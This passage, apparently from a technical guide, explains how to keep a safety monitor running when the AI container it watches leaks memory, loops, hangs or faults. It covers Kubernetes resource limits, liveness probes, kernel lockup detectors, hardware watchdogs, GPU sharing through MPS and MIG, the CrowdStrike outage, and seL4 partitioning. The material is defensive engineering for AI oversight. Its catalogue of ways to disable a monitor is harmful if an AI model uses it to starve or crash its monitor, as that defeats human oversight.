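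The monitor also needs its own pod, even though sharing one with the AI container would let the two easily share files and a network address. When the kubelet evicts a pod, it ends every container inside. Kubernetes also assigns the quality-of-service class to the whole pod, so a monitor with correct settings is still not Guaranteed if the AI container beside it lacks a limit.

### A limit for the AI container and a reservation for the monitor

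A memory limit on the AI container protects the monitor better than any of this scoring. If the operator sets the limit at 48 GB, the leak reaches it after 14 hours, while the host still has 12 GB free. The kernel then runs the OOM killer only inside that container's cgroup, so it cannot kill the monitor, whatever the monitor's score.

However, the kernel may kill only one of the AI container's processes and leave the others waiting for it. The memory.oom.group setting makes the kernel kill them all together, so the monitor can detect a clear failure. The kubelet then restarts the container, and unless someone fixes the leak, the kernel kills it again 14 hours later.

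The kernel can also warn of a leak through memory.high, a second threshold set below the limit. Above it, the kernel slows the container down and reclaims its memory aggressively, but kills nothing. The kernel documentation recommends this setting where an outside process watches the group and can step in. With the Memory QoS feature on, Kubernetes sets the threshold nine-tenths of the way from request to limit by default. With a 32 GB request and a 48 GB limit, the threshold would be 46.4 GB, and the leak would reach it 48 minutes before the limit. The kernel counts these events in a file that the monitor can read if the operator gives it access. The monitor can then detect the leak while the AI container is still working, which it could not do from a heartbeat. On kernels older than 5.9, though, this throttling can trigger a bug that leaves the kernel busy without making progress.

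Even with the limit in place, other programs on the host can cause a memory shortage. The kernel might then reclaim some of the monitor's memory, including program code that the kernel can reload from disk. The monitor would survive but run late, because it would have to wait for the disk. Setting memory.min prevents this by reserving an amount of memory that the kernel will never reclaim. An administrator who sets it by hand also has to set it on the enclosing groups, because a group gets no more protection than its parent allows.

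Kubernetes has only recently made it practical to reserve memory for a monitor. Kubernetes (2026), announcing the changes in version 1.36, describes a policy that sets memory.min only for Guaranteed pods. Earlier versions of the feature reserved all the memory that containers requested, so on a machine with 8 GiB and requests totalling 7 GiB, almost nothing remained for the kernel. In version 1.36 the feature was experimental and off by default, and an operator who turned it on still had to turn on the reservation separately. Kubernetes' *KEP-2570* (2021) lists the feature as beta in version 1.37. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending August 23, 2026* (2026) reported that version's release on 26 August. Kubex's *Moving Beyond OOM Kills*, a vendor's blog post, states that the feature is now on by default. The reservation may still be off, so an operator should check that the monitor's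 memory.min file is not zero.

Shared memory can undermine these limits. If the monitor reads the AI container's outputs from a shared buffer, the kernel charges each part of that buffer to one of the two groups, and the documentation doesn't guarantee which. The monitor's limit should therefore leave room for the entire buffer, or a growing buffer could push the monitor over its limit. Memory on the graphics card must be handled separately.

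### An infinite loop in the AI container

A loop in ordinary program code (user code) cannot hold a processor core for long, because a hardware timer lets the kernel take the core back. On a server with 16 cores, a single looping thread hardly affects the monitor.

If the AI container starts 200 threads that loop continuously, the monitor has to compete for every core. The kernel's normal scheduler divides time fairly between groups on average, and a monitor that needs little time will usually get it within milliseconds. But the scheduler sets no upper limit on how long the monitor may wait, so it does not provide the temporal isolation that the timing condition needs.

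A processor quota limits the AI container's total processor time but does not keep any cores free for the monitor. Writing "1200000 100000" to the container's cpu.max file allows it 1,200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100-millisecond period, the equivalent of 12 cores. The container's 200 threads can still run on all 16 cores for 75 milliseconds, use up the quota and stop for the remaining 25. During those 75 milliseconds, the monitor competes with them for time on every core.

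A processor limit on the monitor itself can do more harm than the loop, but the operator has to set one to make a pod Guaranteed. If the operator chooses a small limit, such as a fifth of a core, the monitor gets 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. Four threads running at once use that up in 5 milliseconds, and the kernel then stops them for the next 95. The warehouse robot from the earlier example had only 20 milliseconds to spare, so this monitor would brake too late even if the AI container were working normally. The kernel records the number of these stops in the group's cpu.stat file, and a test should check that it stays at zero.

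Dedicated cores solve both problems. If the operator enables Kubernetes's "static" processor policy, a Guaranteed pod can have whole cores that no other pod uses, though the kernel and system services may still run on them. The operator should also prevent the AI container from using Linux's real-time scheduling, because real-time processes run ahead of ordinary ones and cpu.max does not limit them.

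A loop can also harm the monitor by filling the disk, commonly with the same error message repeated. Kubernetes starts to free disk space and evict pods when less than 10 per cent remains, but the disk could still fill. The monitor should cut the network connection before it writes a log entry, because it could get stuck on the write if the disk is full.

### What liveness probes do

Even if the monitor stays running, something still has to detect when the AI container has stopped doing useful work. The standard Kubernetes tool for this is the liveness probe, which *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes as a check that the kubelet performs at regular intervals. The kubelet can run a command inside the container, send a web request, try to open a network connection, or make a call in a standard health-checking format. If the check fails several times in a row, the kubelet kills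 the container and restarts it, unless the operator has disabled restarts.

By default, the kubelet checks the container every 10 seconds, waits 1 second for a response and acts after three failures. If the AI container deadlocks just after it passes a check, the next three checks come at 10, 20 and 30 seconds, and the last one times out at 31. The kubelet then signals the container to shut down and kills it if it is still running 30 seconds later. A deadlocked container may therefore remain for a little over a minute. At the fastest settings the total is about three seconds, still ten times too slow for the robot. For an AI agent on a company network, a minute may be good enough if the agent has really stopped, but it is a long time if the agent is still sending requests.

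A probe's coverage depends on what the operator tells it to check. In a teaching example from Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes*, a container creates a file when it starts and deletes it 30 seconds later. The probe tries to read the file every 5 seconds. Once the file is gone, the probe fails and the kubelet restarts the container. But a real program that created such a file once and then deadlocked would pass for ever. A network-connection probe is almost as weak, since it needs only an open port, and Linux can accept a connection on behalf of a program that has hung. The kubelet also fails open, since it treats a container without a probe as healthy and takes no action when a check gives an unclear result.

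A model server under heavy load may answer its liveness probe too slowly, and if the kubelet restarts it, the remaining servers get more work and may fail the same check. AI containers take a long time to load their models, so operators give them a startup probe. The kubelet doesn't run the liveness probe until the startup probe has succeeded, which can leave the container without a liveness check for five minutes with the settings in the example. If the monitor hangs, a liveness probe on it will trigger a restart, but the AI container keeps running in the meantime unless someone has designed it to stop.

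A monitor can also act without the kubelet. If the operator gives it write access to the AI container's cgroup, it can write "1" to the cgroup.kill file, and the kernel kills every process in the group, including any that start during the kill. This is quick and does not need the AI container's cooperation, but it needs a working kernel and does not stop wheels that are already turning.

### Loops and stuck calls inside the kernel

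When a program reads a file or uses a graphics card, the processor runs kernel code on its behalf. A driver bug may leave that code stuck in a loop. The kernel often cannot interrupt its own code to run another process, so the loop may tie up a core regardless of the operator's quotas. A monitor on a different core keeps running until it needs something that the stuck core has locked, then stalls as Pathfinder's bc_dist task did.

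Linux has built-in detectors for two kinds of kernel lockup, described in the kernel documentation's *Softlockup detector and hardlockup detector (aka nmi_watchdog)*. In a soft lockup, kernel code loops for more than 20 seconds without letting other tasks run on that core, although the core still responds to interrupts. To detect this, a small, very high-priority job on each core regularly records the time, and a timer interrupt checks every 4 seconds how old the record is. In a hard lockup, the core does not respond to ordinary interrupts either. The kernel therefore uses an interrupt that code cannot block, which arrives every 10 seconds. The detector raises an alarm if no timer interrupt has occurred since the previous check.

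By default, the kernel responds to both by logging a message and leaving the core locked up. An administrator can instead set the kernel to panic, which deliberately stops the whole system, and to reboot after a set time. That may be better for an unattended machine, but it also stops the monitor.

By default, the lockup detectors also skip cores that use nohz_full. This Linux option keeps chosen cores almost free of timer interrupts so that the kernel disturbs the programs on them as little as possible, and the detectors' own timer would defeat that purpose. An engineer might well choose nohz_full for a monitor's dedicated core. If the monitor then hangs in a call to a faulty driver, the kernel won't report it unless the administrator has turned the detectors back on for that core.

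A driver call can also get stuck without looping, for example while waiting for a device that never responds. The process then uses no processor time, so neither detector reacts. Linux often cannot kill a process in this state until the device responds, and even cgroup.kill has no immediate effect. A monitor that is running correctly may therefore be unable to remove the AI container, so it should be able to reach the safe state without killing anything. It can still cut the network or apply the brakes, provided those actions don't go through the same driver.

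### What survives a kernel panic

The monitor keeps running when an ordinary process in the AI container crashes. It can detect the crash from the missing heartbeat or, usually faster, from the closed connection. A kernel panic stops both containers, the kubelet and the lockup detectors at once.

Two parts of a typical server keep running after a kernel panic. One is the hardware watchdog, a timer in the server's chips that Linux presents to programs as a device file. A program opens the file and must then write to it regularly. After a panic, the program stops writing, the timer runs out, and the server resets. The other is the management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board with its own processor, software and, usually, network connection. Administrators use it to switch the server off and on remotely. It runs whenever the server has mains power, even if the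 main processor is off, and often has its own watchdog timer.

| Mechanism | What it detects | Where it runs | After a kernel panic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness probe | A container that fails its checks | Kubelet, on the host's kernel | Stops |
| Soft-lockup detector | Kernel code that keeps other tasks off a core | Inside the kernel | Stops |
| Hard-lockup detector | A core that ignores ordinary interrupts | Inside the kernel | Stops |
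| Hardware watchdog | No restart signal from software | Timer in the server's chips | Resets the server |
| Management controller | Depends on its set-up | Separate computer on the main board | Keeps running and can cut the power |

The hardware watchdog has the same weakness as Toyota's timer if the wrong program restarts it. Often that program is a general system service, which will keep restarting the timer even when the AI container and the monitor are both dead. It is better for the monitor to restart the timer, and only after its own checks have passed. If the monitor then hangs, gets no processor time or is killed by the OOM killer, the server resets, so the design fails closed. The administrator also has to set the nowayout option, which keeps the timer running when a program closes the device file.

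Resetting the server does not by itself make the system safe. A server takes minutes to restart, and during that time a robot's wheels follow the motor controller's default behaviour when it receives no instructions. An AI agent is harmless while the machine is down, but the container software may start it again before the monitor is ready. To keep the agent off the network until then, an operator can block the AI container's network access by default and let the monitor open it. The server's management controller can cut the power and leave it off, but it cannot evaluate an AI system's behaviour, and it shares the server's main board and power supply.

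### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a security monitor caused one of the largest computer failures on record. The monitor was CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, which watches computers for signs of an attack and runs partly inside the Windows kernel. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a routine update with new patterns to look for, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops.

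CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new kind of pattern, added in February, that had 21 input fields when the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody saw the error for five months because every test and every earlier update accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the patterns in the July update specified a value for that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20, reached memory that it had no valid access to, and crashed. The error would have ended only the program itself in an ordinary program, but the sensor ran as a kernel driver, so Windows crashed too.

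The sensor ran in the kernel because from there it can monitor every process that starts and every file that changes, and can block an action before it happens. It also loads early in the boot process so that malicious software cannot start first. This made the failure worse, because a computer that restarted loaded the sensor and the faulty file again. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

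Here the monitor brought down the system it watched, the reverse of the usual worry for a safety monitor. The watched system was healthy, but the shared kernel spread the monitor's failure to everything else on the machine. The shutdown was an accident rather than a deliberate fail-closed response, and stopping is not a safe state for a hospital's computers. The update was also a common cause of failure across machines, so a company that kept a spare Windows server with the same sensor could have lost both servers at once.

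CrowdStrike stresses that the update contained configuration data, not code. Microsoft's testing programme had certified the sensor, but only with the data files that existed at the time. The distinction matters little to an engineer, because a kernel program that interprets data can crash on bad data. CrowdStrike's remedies included a check on the length of the list, tests that use every field, and staged releases, so that a bad file reaches a few machines first. The length check would have prevented this crash, and staged release would have limited any crash of this type.

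Microsoft went further and set out to let security tools work from outside the kernel. Redmond Channel Partner (2025) reported in June 2025 that Microsoft would open a new platform for this in July, as a private preview for antivirus makers, including CrowdStrike. David Weston, the Microsoft vice-president in charge of the work, described the early version in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* as more of a minimum viable product. It was optional at that stage, so vendors could stay in the kernel. CrowdStrike had written in 2024 that significant work remained before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver.

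On Linux, too, a monitor that loads its own kernel module can observe more, but a bug in it can crash the AI container, the host and the monitor itself. Linux also lets a program load small pieces of checking code, called eBPF programs, into the kernel. The kernel inspects them first and rejects any that could read outside their permitted memory. This guards against the type of error that stopped the Windows machines, though a bug in the inspection could still let one through.

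### A virtual machine for each container

Some container systems, such as Kata Containers, start a small virtual machine for each container or pod. The AI container then has its own kernel, so a kernel panic there stops only that virtual machine. The monitor, in another virtual machine or directly on the host, can detect that the AI container has stopped responding and act.

Loops inside the guest kernel also become less dangerous. The host runs each of the virtual machine's processors as an ordinary thread, so its scheduler can take a core away even if the guest kernel is stuck with interrupts off. A memory leak can fill the virtual machine only up to its fixed size, and the guest kernel then runs its own OOM killer. The host's OOM killer matters only if the operator has assigned the virtual machines more memory than the host has. In that case it may kill an entire virtual machine, so the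 monitor's virtual machine needs the same reservation as before.

Running the AI container in a virtual machine uses some memory for each extra kernel and slows startup. From outside, the monitor can no longer read the container's process list or memory counters directly, so it has to rely on heartbeats or on a helper program inside the virtual machine, which may fail with everything else there. The AI container and the monitor still share the host's kernel, the hypervisor, the main board and the power supply.

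The graphics card is harder to divide. An operator can assign a whole card to the AI container's virtual machine, which moves the driver, a large and complicated piece of kernel code, out of the host's kernel. But then a monitor that is a neural network needs a second card or a way to share the first.

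## A monitor model that shares a GPU with the AI it watches

Some monitors have to be neural networks because nobody can write their check as a simple rule. A robot might use a small network to find people in camera images, and a company might use a language model to read each command that an AI agent is about to run. Such a monitor seldom needs a whole graphics processor (GPU). *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads*, a post on NVIDIA's developer blog, describes speech models that each occupy an entire GPU but use only a fraction of its memory. An operator can avoid buying a second GPU by running the monitor on the same one as the AI. The memory and processor limits described earlier don't cover the GPU, so the operator needs another way to isolate the monitor from the AI.

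### Three ways to share a GPU

A GPU runs programs on many processing units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Engineers call these GPU programs kernels, but they are unrelated to the Linux kernel. Each process that uses the GPU normally has its own context, which holds its address space, memory and work queues.

The simplest way to share a GPU is time-slicing, in which the GPU switches between contexts and runs one at a time. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, every process gets an equal share of the time, and a pod can run any number of processes. A hypothetical monitor model needs 10 milliseconds of GPU time to check an image. If it shares the GPU with one busy AI process, the check takes about 20 milliseconds. If the AI container runs nine such processes, the check takes about 100 milliseconds, and the warehouse robot had only 20 to spare.

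NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run GPU programs at the same time, so one process can use SMs that another leaves idle. The processes connect as clients to an MPS server, which owns a single context and submits all their work through it. Each client keeps a separate address space, so the AI container cannot overwrite the monitor's data. The operator can cap the share of SMs that a client uses, but NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* notes that a cap does not reserve SMs for that client. To protect the monitor, the operator has to cap the AI container.

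Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself into as many as seven smaller GPUs, each with its own SMs and memory.

With time-slicing and MPS, all processes take GPU memory from one pool. When the pool runs out, the driver refuses the next request that doesn't fit, whichever process makes it, rather than killing a process as Linux does when main memory runs out. *GPU Virtualization with MIG*, a set of conference slides by Panchal, describes running two copies of a video-generation model under MPS on an H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB. Each copy needed about 55 GB, and one ran out of memory while the other finished. The process that fails could be the monitor, so a monitor model should claim all its memory at startup and keep it. MPS also lets the operator set a memory limit for each client, which would stop a leak in the AI container before it emptied the pool.

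### Why one client's fault can end the others

A GPU divides its time between groups of work queues, called time-slice groups. Normally each process has its own group. MPS puts the clients' queues for SM work into one group within one context, which lets their programs run at the same time.

When an SM hits an error such as an illegal instruction, the hardware reports the type of error but not the queue it came from. NVIDIA's firmware, which runs on a small processor inside the GPU, then removes the whole group. This destroys the shared context, and every client loses its work on the GPU.

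The MPS server reports the fault to every client and accepts no new clients until all the affected ones have exited. If the AI process has deadlocked and never exits, a restarted monitor cannot use the GPU until somebody kills that process.

A fatal fault can also end clients on GPUs that the faulty client never used. In an example from NVIDIA, client A runs on GPU 0, client B on GPUs 0 and 1, and client C on GPU 1. A fatal fault in A ends C as well, because B runs on both GPUs.

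When the AI model and its monitor fail together, the rest of the AI container still runs on the main processor, so the robot may keep moving and an agent may keep sending commands. A small program on the main processor should therefore make the final decision. To fail closed, it should apply the brakes or cut the network when the monitor model stops delivering fresh verdicts.

### What happened when researchers induced the faults

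Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, catalogued 19 fault scenarios and checked the catalogue on four NVIDIA GPUs (the RTX A6000, L40, A100 and H100). Fourteen are faults in the memory management unit, which translates program addresses into physical locations. Five of those cannot arise through NVIDIA's normal programming interface, which leaves nine to test. The remaining five of the 19 are errors in the streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The study left out faults that disable the entire GPU, such as overheating.

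For the memory faults, one client triggered the fault while a second repeatedly launched a GPU program and checked for errors. For the SM errors, the second client was a language-model server.

| Fault in the first client | Scenarios tested | Second client under standard MPS |
|---|---|---|
| SM accesses memory that is out of bounds, forbidden, already released or unable to move | 6 | Died in all 6 |
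| Out-of-bounds access by the unit that reads commands | 1 | Died |
| Out-of-bounds or forbidden access by the copy engine, which moves data | 2 | Survived both |
| SM error: stack overflow, illegal instruction, local access out of range, misaligned address or wrong address space | 5 | Died in all 5 |

Of the 14 faults, 12 terminated the other client. The copy-engine faults did not, because each client has a separate time-slice group for copying, and the firmware removed only the faulty group. This count doesn't measure how often each fault occurs, but memory faults seem to be common. Liu and colleagues cite a field study of H100s, covering more than 2.1 million GPU-hours, in which memory faults made up 94 per cent of reported errors.

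### Containing memory faults

Unlike the SM errors, memory faults arrive with a record of the queue that caused them, and the part of NVIDIA's driver that handles them is open source. The researchers added about 1,000 lines of code to it, which handle a fault as follows:

1. The memory unit stalls the bad access, and the driver uses the queue number to identify the faulty client.
2. The driver stops the shared group from fetching new work and asks the GPU to suspend it. The GPU cannot complete the suspension while the bad access is unresolved.
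3. The driver points the bad address at a dummy page of memory that holds nobody's data, and the GPU retries the access. This time it succeeds, so the firmware never learns of a fatal fault. The suspension then takes effect before the faulty client can continue.
4. The MPS control program removes the faulty client, and the driver lets the others resume.

With this change, the second client survived all nine memory faults. In a longer test, a language-model server kept the same throughput as in a run without a fault. Under standard MPS, the server crashed immediately. The new code runs only when a fatal memory fault occurs, so it adds no work to normal operation.

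Removing a single faulty client took between about 100 and 190 milliseconds in most tests, and 263 milliseconds when the surviving client was a language model running on two GPUs. Removing up to eight faulty clients took as long as 1,040 milliseconds. That delay matters more to a safety monitor than to a language-model server. The driver halts the shared group in step 2 and releases the survivors in step 4, so the monitor is presumably paused for most of that time. Such a pause could easily be missed in a graph of throughput. A quarter of a second is tolerable for a monitor that reads an agent's commands, but it would make the robot brake too late. The code is also a research prototype and isn't part of NVIDIA's standard driver.

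### A standby that takes over

The closed firmware handles SM errors, so the researchers could not contain them in the same way and made recovery fast instead. Each client has a standby process that starts in advance and waits in its own context outside MPS. Both processes map the same physical GPU memory, so the model's weights and any saved intermediate results stay in place when the active process dies. The standby detects the closed connection and continues from the last saved point.

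The standby took over after all five kinds of SM error. The table compares how long each application took to regain its earlier progress on H100s with how long an ordinary restart took.

| Application | With standby | Ordinary restart |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, one GPU | 28 ms | 19.5 s |
| Language model, two GPUs | 48 ms | 21.0 s |
| ResNet50, an image classifier | 135 ms | 2.6 s |
| Image generator | 629 ms | 17.4 s |

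On an A6000, a language-model server produced no output for 355 milliseconds after an illegal instruction. The gap was 5.5 seconds with a standby that had to reload the weights from main memory. Each standby uses about 600 MiB of GPU memory, and saving progress lowers normal throughput by about 1 per cent.

ResNet50 is the closest of these to a small monitor model, and its 135-millisecond gap is again too long for the robot. The scheme also restores every client, including the one that caused the fault, and the clients take turns on the GPU until the operator removes the faulty one. It would be better to restore the safety monitor first and keep the AI stopped until the monitor is ready.

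NVIDIA states that time-slicing provides no memory or fault isolation, but its documentation elsewhere lists fault isolation as a property of separate contexts. In these tests, the standbys survived because they had separate contexts. An illegal memory access under time-slicing should therefore end only the process that made it, but running out of memory or a fault in the whole GPU can still affect every process on it. The evidence is incomplete because the standbys were idle when the faults occurred.

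NVIDIA has since added some isolation to MPS. Starting with driver version r610, an operator can give each client exclusive SMs, known as static partitions. The driver can then trace an SM error to its owner and end only that client's work. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* calls this partial isolation and warns that it does not cover every GPU failure. Static partitioning also loses much of the benefit of MPS, since no client can use another's idle SMs. Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on an older driver, so their results are not evidence for or against the claim.

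### Stopping the AI without damaging the monitor

Under MPS, killing the AI container can harm the monitor. If a client dies while it still has work on the GPU, the server and the other clients can hang, fail or produce corrupted results, and NVIDIA advises restarting them all. An ordinary crash, Linux's out-of-memory killer, a failed liveness probe and the cgroup.kill file can all end the AI container in this way. A user's post on NVIDIA's forum, *Mps server meet sticky error when one process have segmentation fault*, with logs from November 2025, reports that the MPS server on Thor, a chip for cars and robots, was stuck in an error state after two or three runs in which one process crashed.

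Corrupted results are worse than a hang, because the monitor would keep sending heartbeats while its outputs were wrong. One defence is to regularly give the monitor model an input with a known answer, such as a picture of a person in the robot's path, and to stop the robot if the model's answer is wrong.

The safe way to stop a client is to ask the MPS control program to terminate it, wait for confirmation, and only then kill the process. The request must use the host's process number, which differs from the number inside the container. NVIDIA doesn't support the command on Tegra, its family of chips for embedded devices, so a robot's designer may not have this option. In any case, the monitor should reach the safe state before it tries to kill any process.

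### What MIG separates

MIG enforces the boundary between programs in hardware. NVIDIA (2025) gives the example of the 40 GB A100, which has eight 5 GB memory slices and seven compute slices that the operator combines in a few fixed sizes. Each GPU instance has its own SMs, cache banks, memory controllers and the paths between them, so a program that floods its memory controllers should slow down only itself. Time-slicing and ordinary MPS lack this temporal isolation.

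The operator can divide a GPU instance into compute instances, but these share its memory, and Panchal warns that they can run out of memory together. The monitor therefore needs its own GPU instance, not just its own compute instance.

MIG's fixed instance sizes waste capacity. On an H100, two instances with three compute slices each leave a seventh of the SMs unused. The operator can change the layout only when the instances are idle, and must reset an A100 before turning on MIG, according to Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)*. GPUs in MIG mode also cannot exchange data directly with each other, according to NVIDIA's 2025 guide. That rules out MIG for many of the largest models, which run across several GPUs.

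On its product page, NVIDIA claims that a failure in an application on one instance doesn't affect applications on the others. The separate memory paths make this plausible, but NVIDIA is describing its own product. In Panchal's independent runs, two video-generation jobs finished side by side in separate instances of an H100, but neither job crashed, so the runs provide little evidence of fault isolation. An operator could test the claim by triggering the first fault in Liu and colleagues' catalogue in the AI's instance while the monitor model works in the other. This takes only a GPU program that writes past the end of its memory.

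MIG instances still share one GPU driver in one host kernel, so a kernel panic stops the monitor too. They also share the card's power supply and its connection to the host. Separate virtual machines would give each instance its own guest kernel, but the instances would still share the host kernel and that power supply and connection.

### Error reports and resets

When something goes wrong on a GPU, NVIDIA's driver writes a numbered report called an Xid to the system log. A small program on the CPU can read the log even if the GPU has stopped, so Xids are a useful second source of warnings. Like a watchdog, though, they don't reveal when a model gives wrong answers.

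NVIDIA's *Xid Errors* explains the common Xid codes. Xids 13 and 31 usually mean a program made an illegal access. Xid 94 means a memory hardware error affected a single application, and the others can continue. Xid 95 means such an error affected several applications, and the GPU needs a reset before they can restart. Xid 79 means the driver can no longer reach the GPU. On newer GPUs, Xid 154 can give the recovery action, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog*. A program that detects Xid 79 or 95 should bring the machine to its safe state at once, because the monitor model has probably lost its GPU or is about to.

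*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), a field study, found that an H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often, on average, as an A100. On recent data-centre GPUs, most of these errors affect only one application, but according to NVIDIA's *Error Containment*, rare ones may affect all the work on the GPU.

Resetting a GPU stops everything running on it, including the monitor. For some memory errors, NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* tell administrators to move new work elsewhere, wait for all running work to finish and then reset. This is orderly if the AI stops too, but the AI must not keep running while the monitor is stopped.

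GPU resets do not always work. In one forum post, *[Multi-GPU] 4x RTX 3090 "GPU has fallen off the bus*, a user lost contact with one of four GPUs. Two attempts to reset it failed, and then the computer hung while shutting down. Another user's log, in *Nvidia fails hard and PC (Manjaro) unresponsive*, shows the driver waiting six seconds for a reply from the GPU's firmware. These are single, unverified reports from desktop machines, but a monitor whose main thread made a call that blocked for that long would miss every deadline in the robot example.

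A reset can also affect a monitor model on a neighbouring GPU. Some servers link their GPUs directly so that they can exchange data quickly. AMD calls its link XGMI and a linked group a hive. According to AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems*, administrators should not assume that resetting one GPU leaves the rest of its hive unaffected. The reset may take down the links, and GPUs that were exchanging data with the reset one may have timeouts or errors. An affected program has to rebuild everything it had on the GPU, including its memory and queues.

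AMD also warns against relying on the setting that hides some GPUs from a program, because a reset affects the same GPUs regardless. Containers are a stronger barrier but still share one GPU driver. AMD recommends one workload per hive where possible. It considers giving a virtual machine a complete hive the strongest commonly available isolation, provided the operator tests it first. A monitor model should therefore run in a different hive from the AI, or on a separate card with no direct link to the AI's GPUs.

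The table covers failures caused by the AI container when the monitor model runs as another process on the same GPU. "No test found" marks outcomes that are based on a manufacturer's documentation or on the design alone.

| Sharing mode | Illegal memory access | Exhausted GPU memory | GPU program that never finishes | Reset of the whole GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Monitor should survive in its own context; tested only with idle standbys | Monitor's next memory request may fail; no test found | Monitor should still get its turns, but late; no test found | Monitor stops; no test found |
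| MPS | Monitor dies in 7 of 9 scenarios (Liu and colleagues) | One process fails and the others survive (Panchal); monitor could be the one that fails | Monitor competes for SMs unless the AI has a cap; no test found | Monitor stops; no test found |
| MPS with static partitions | NVIDIA claims partial isolation; no test found | Monitor needs a memory limit on the AI; no test found | Monitor keeps its own SMs; no test found | Monitor stops; no test found |
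| MIG, separate GPU instances | NVIDIA claims that the monitor is unaffected; no test found | Monitor keeps its own memory; no test found | Monitor keeps its own SMs and memory paths; no test found | Monitor stops; no test found |

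## A separation kernel in flight: seL4 on the Unmanned Little Bird

The containers and GPU partitions described so far all depend on a Linux kernel, and one faulty driver in that kernel can stop the AI and its monitor together. One remedy is to put a much smaller kernel underneath and run Linux on top of it in a virtual machine. Between 2012 and 2017, engineers did this on a full-sized helicopter using seL4, the microkernel with machine-checked proofs. They then tested the helicopter against cyber attacks while it was flying with a pilot on board.

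The work was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. HACMS set out to build vehicles that resist attackers. That goal depends on fault isolation, as does building monitors that survive crashes.

### Two aircraft, each with two computers

Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, describes work on two aircraft. The team included Rockwell Collins (an avionics company), Boeing, the software firm Galois and the Australian group that developed seL4. They started with a commercial quadcopter and then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 metres long and weighing about 2,100 kilograms. The helicopter can fly itself, but on test flights it carries a safety pilot who can override the computers.

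Each aircraft had a flight computer, which read the flight sensors and moved the controls, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground station and managed the camera. seL4 ran only on the mission computers. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, the commercial operating system that Mars Pathfinder had used, and the quadcopter's ran a small system without memory protection. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues call VxWorks acceptable on the helicopter because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer. Flight control, the most critical function, had its own hardware from the start, so the seL4 tests covered only isolation among the mission computer's programs.

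### Rebuilding the mission computer

The helicopter's original mission software was about 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux, with no internal barriers. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, explains how Boeing's engineers rebuilt it:

1. They moved all the existing software into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This alone protects nothing, because everything still runs together, but it makes the next steps possible.
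2. They split the software between several partitions and allowed only the communication that each one needed.
3. They rewrote the critical parts as small programs that run directly on seL4, without Linux.
4. They assessed the security of the whole system from the isolation between its parts and the quality of each part.

In the final version, the camera software and the data recorder stayed in two separate Linux guests, while the flight-related functions ran outside Linux. One new component checked that commands came from the ground station, and another checked that the station had the authority to give them. The engineers wrote most of these parts in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. Boeing had to replace the mission computer's processor board because the old chip lacked the hardware support for virtual machines that seL4 needs.

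The component closest to a safety monitor was a geofence, which kept the helicopter inside a permitted rectangle. It rejected any uploaded route that left the rectangle. During flight it also checked the helicopter's position and velocity, and if the helicopter was about to cross the boundary, it overrode the current command and made the helicopter circle inside.

### How seL4 keeps partitions apart

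The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C. It manages threads, memory mappings, messages and interrupts, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. Device drivers run outside the kernel, as does the software that imitates hardware for each Linux guest. If that software fails, its guest stops but the other partitions continue.

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability refers to an object the kernel manages, such as a thread, and lists what the holder may do with it. A program cannot stop a thread without a capability for it. To send a message, a program needs a capability with the right to send to a particular endpoint, an object through which the kernel passes messages between programs. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so programs cannot forge them.

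Likewise, a partition can map a piece of memory only if it holds a capability for that memory. The processor translates each address a program uses into a physical location through tables that seL4 controls. If none of the AI partition's tables map the monitor's memory, no instruction the AI runs can reach it.

If the AI partition's only capability leading outside is the right to send messages to the monitor, the AI software can change only its own data, the monitor's message buffer and the record of whether the monitor is waiting for a message. The monitor still has to treat each message as possibly malformed.

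A system as large as the quadcopter's mission computer has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and an error in setting them up could break the isolation. The engineers therefore described the partitions and channels in a short design file, and the CAmkES tool generated the detailed configuration and a proof that it matched the design. seL4 is more general than the separation kernel Rushby defined, since running programs can pass capabilities to one another. But HACMS fixed the partitions and channels in advance, and seL4 works as a separation kernel in that configuration.

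### What the proofs cover

The developers proved seL4's properties in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The central result is functional correctness, meaning the C code does only what the kernel's specification allows. The main benefit for a monitor is that the seL4 kernel, unlike a Linux host, is guaranteed not to crash or hang because of a bug in its own code, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

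Two further results concern the integrity and confidentiality of partitions. Integrity means that a partition cannot change data unless the access policy permits it, whatever calls it makes to the kernel. Confidentiality means that a partition cannot learn about another without permission. The developers also proved that no partition can gain more rights than the policy gives it, so an engineer can check the policy once instead of every state the system might reach. For one family of ARM processors, they extended the proofs from the C code to the compiled program that the processor runs.

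All of this depends on assumptions:

- **Hardware.** The proofs assume that the processor and memory work as specified. A flipped bit, like the one that could have stopped Toyota's Task X, could corrupt seL4's own tables.
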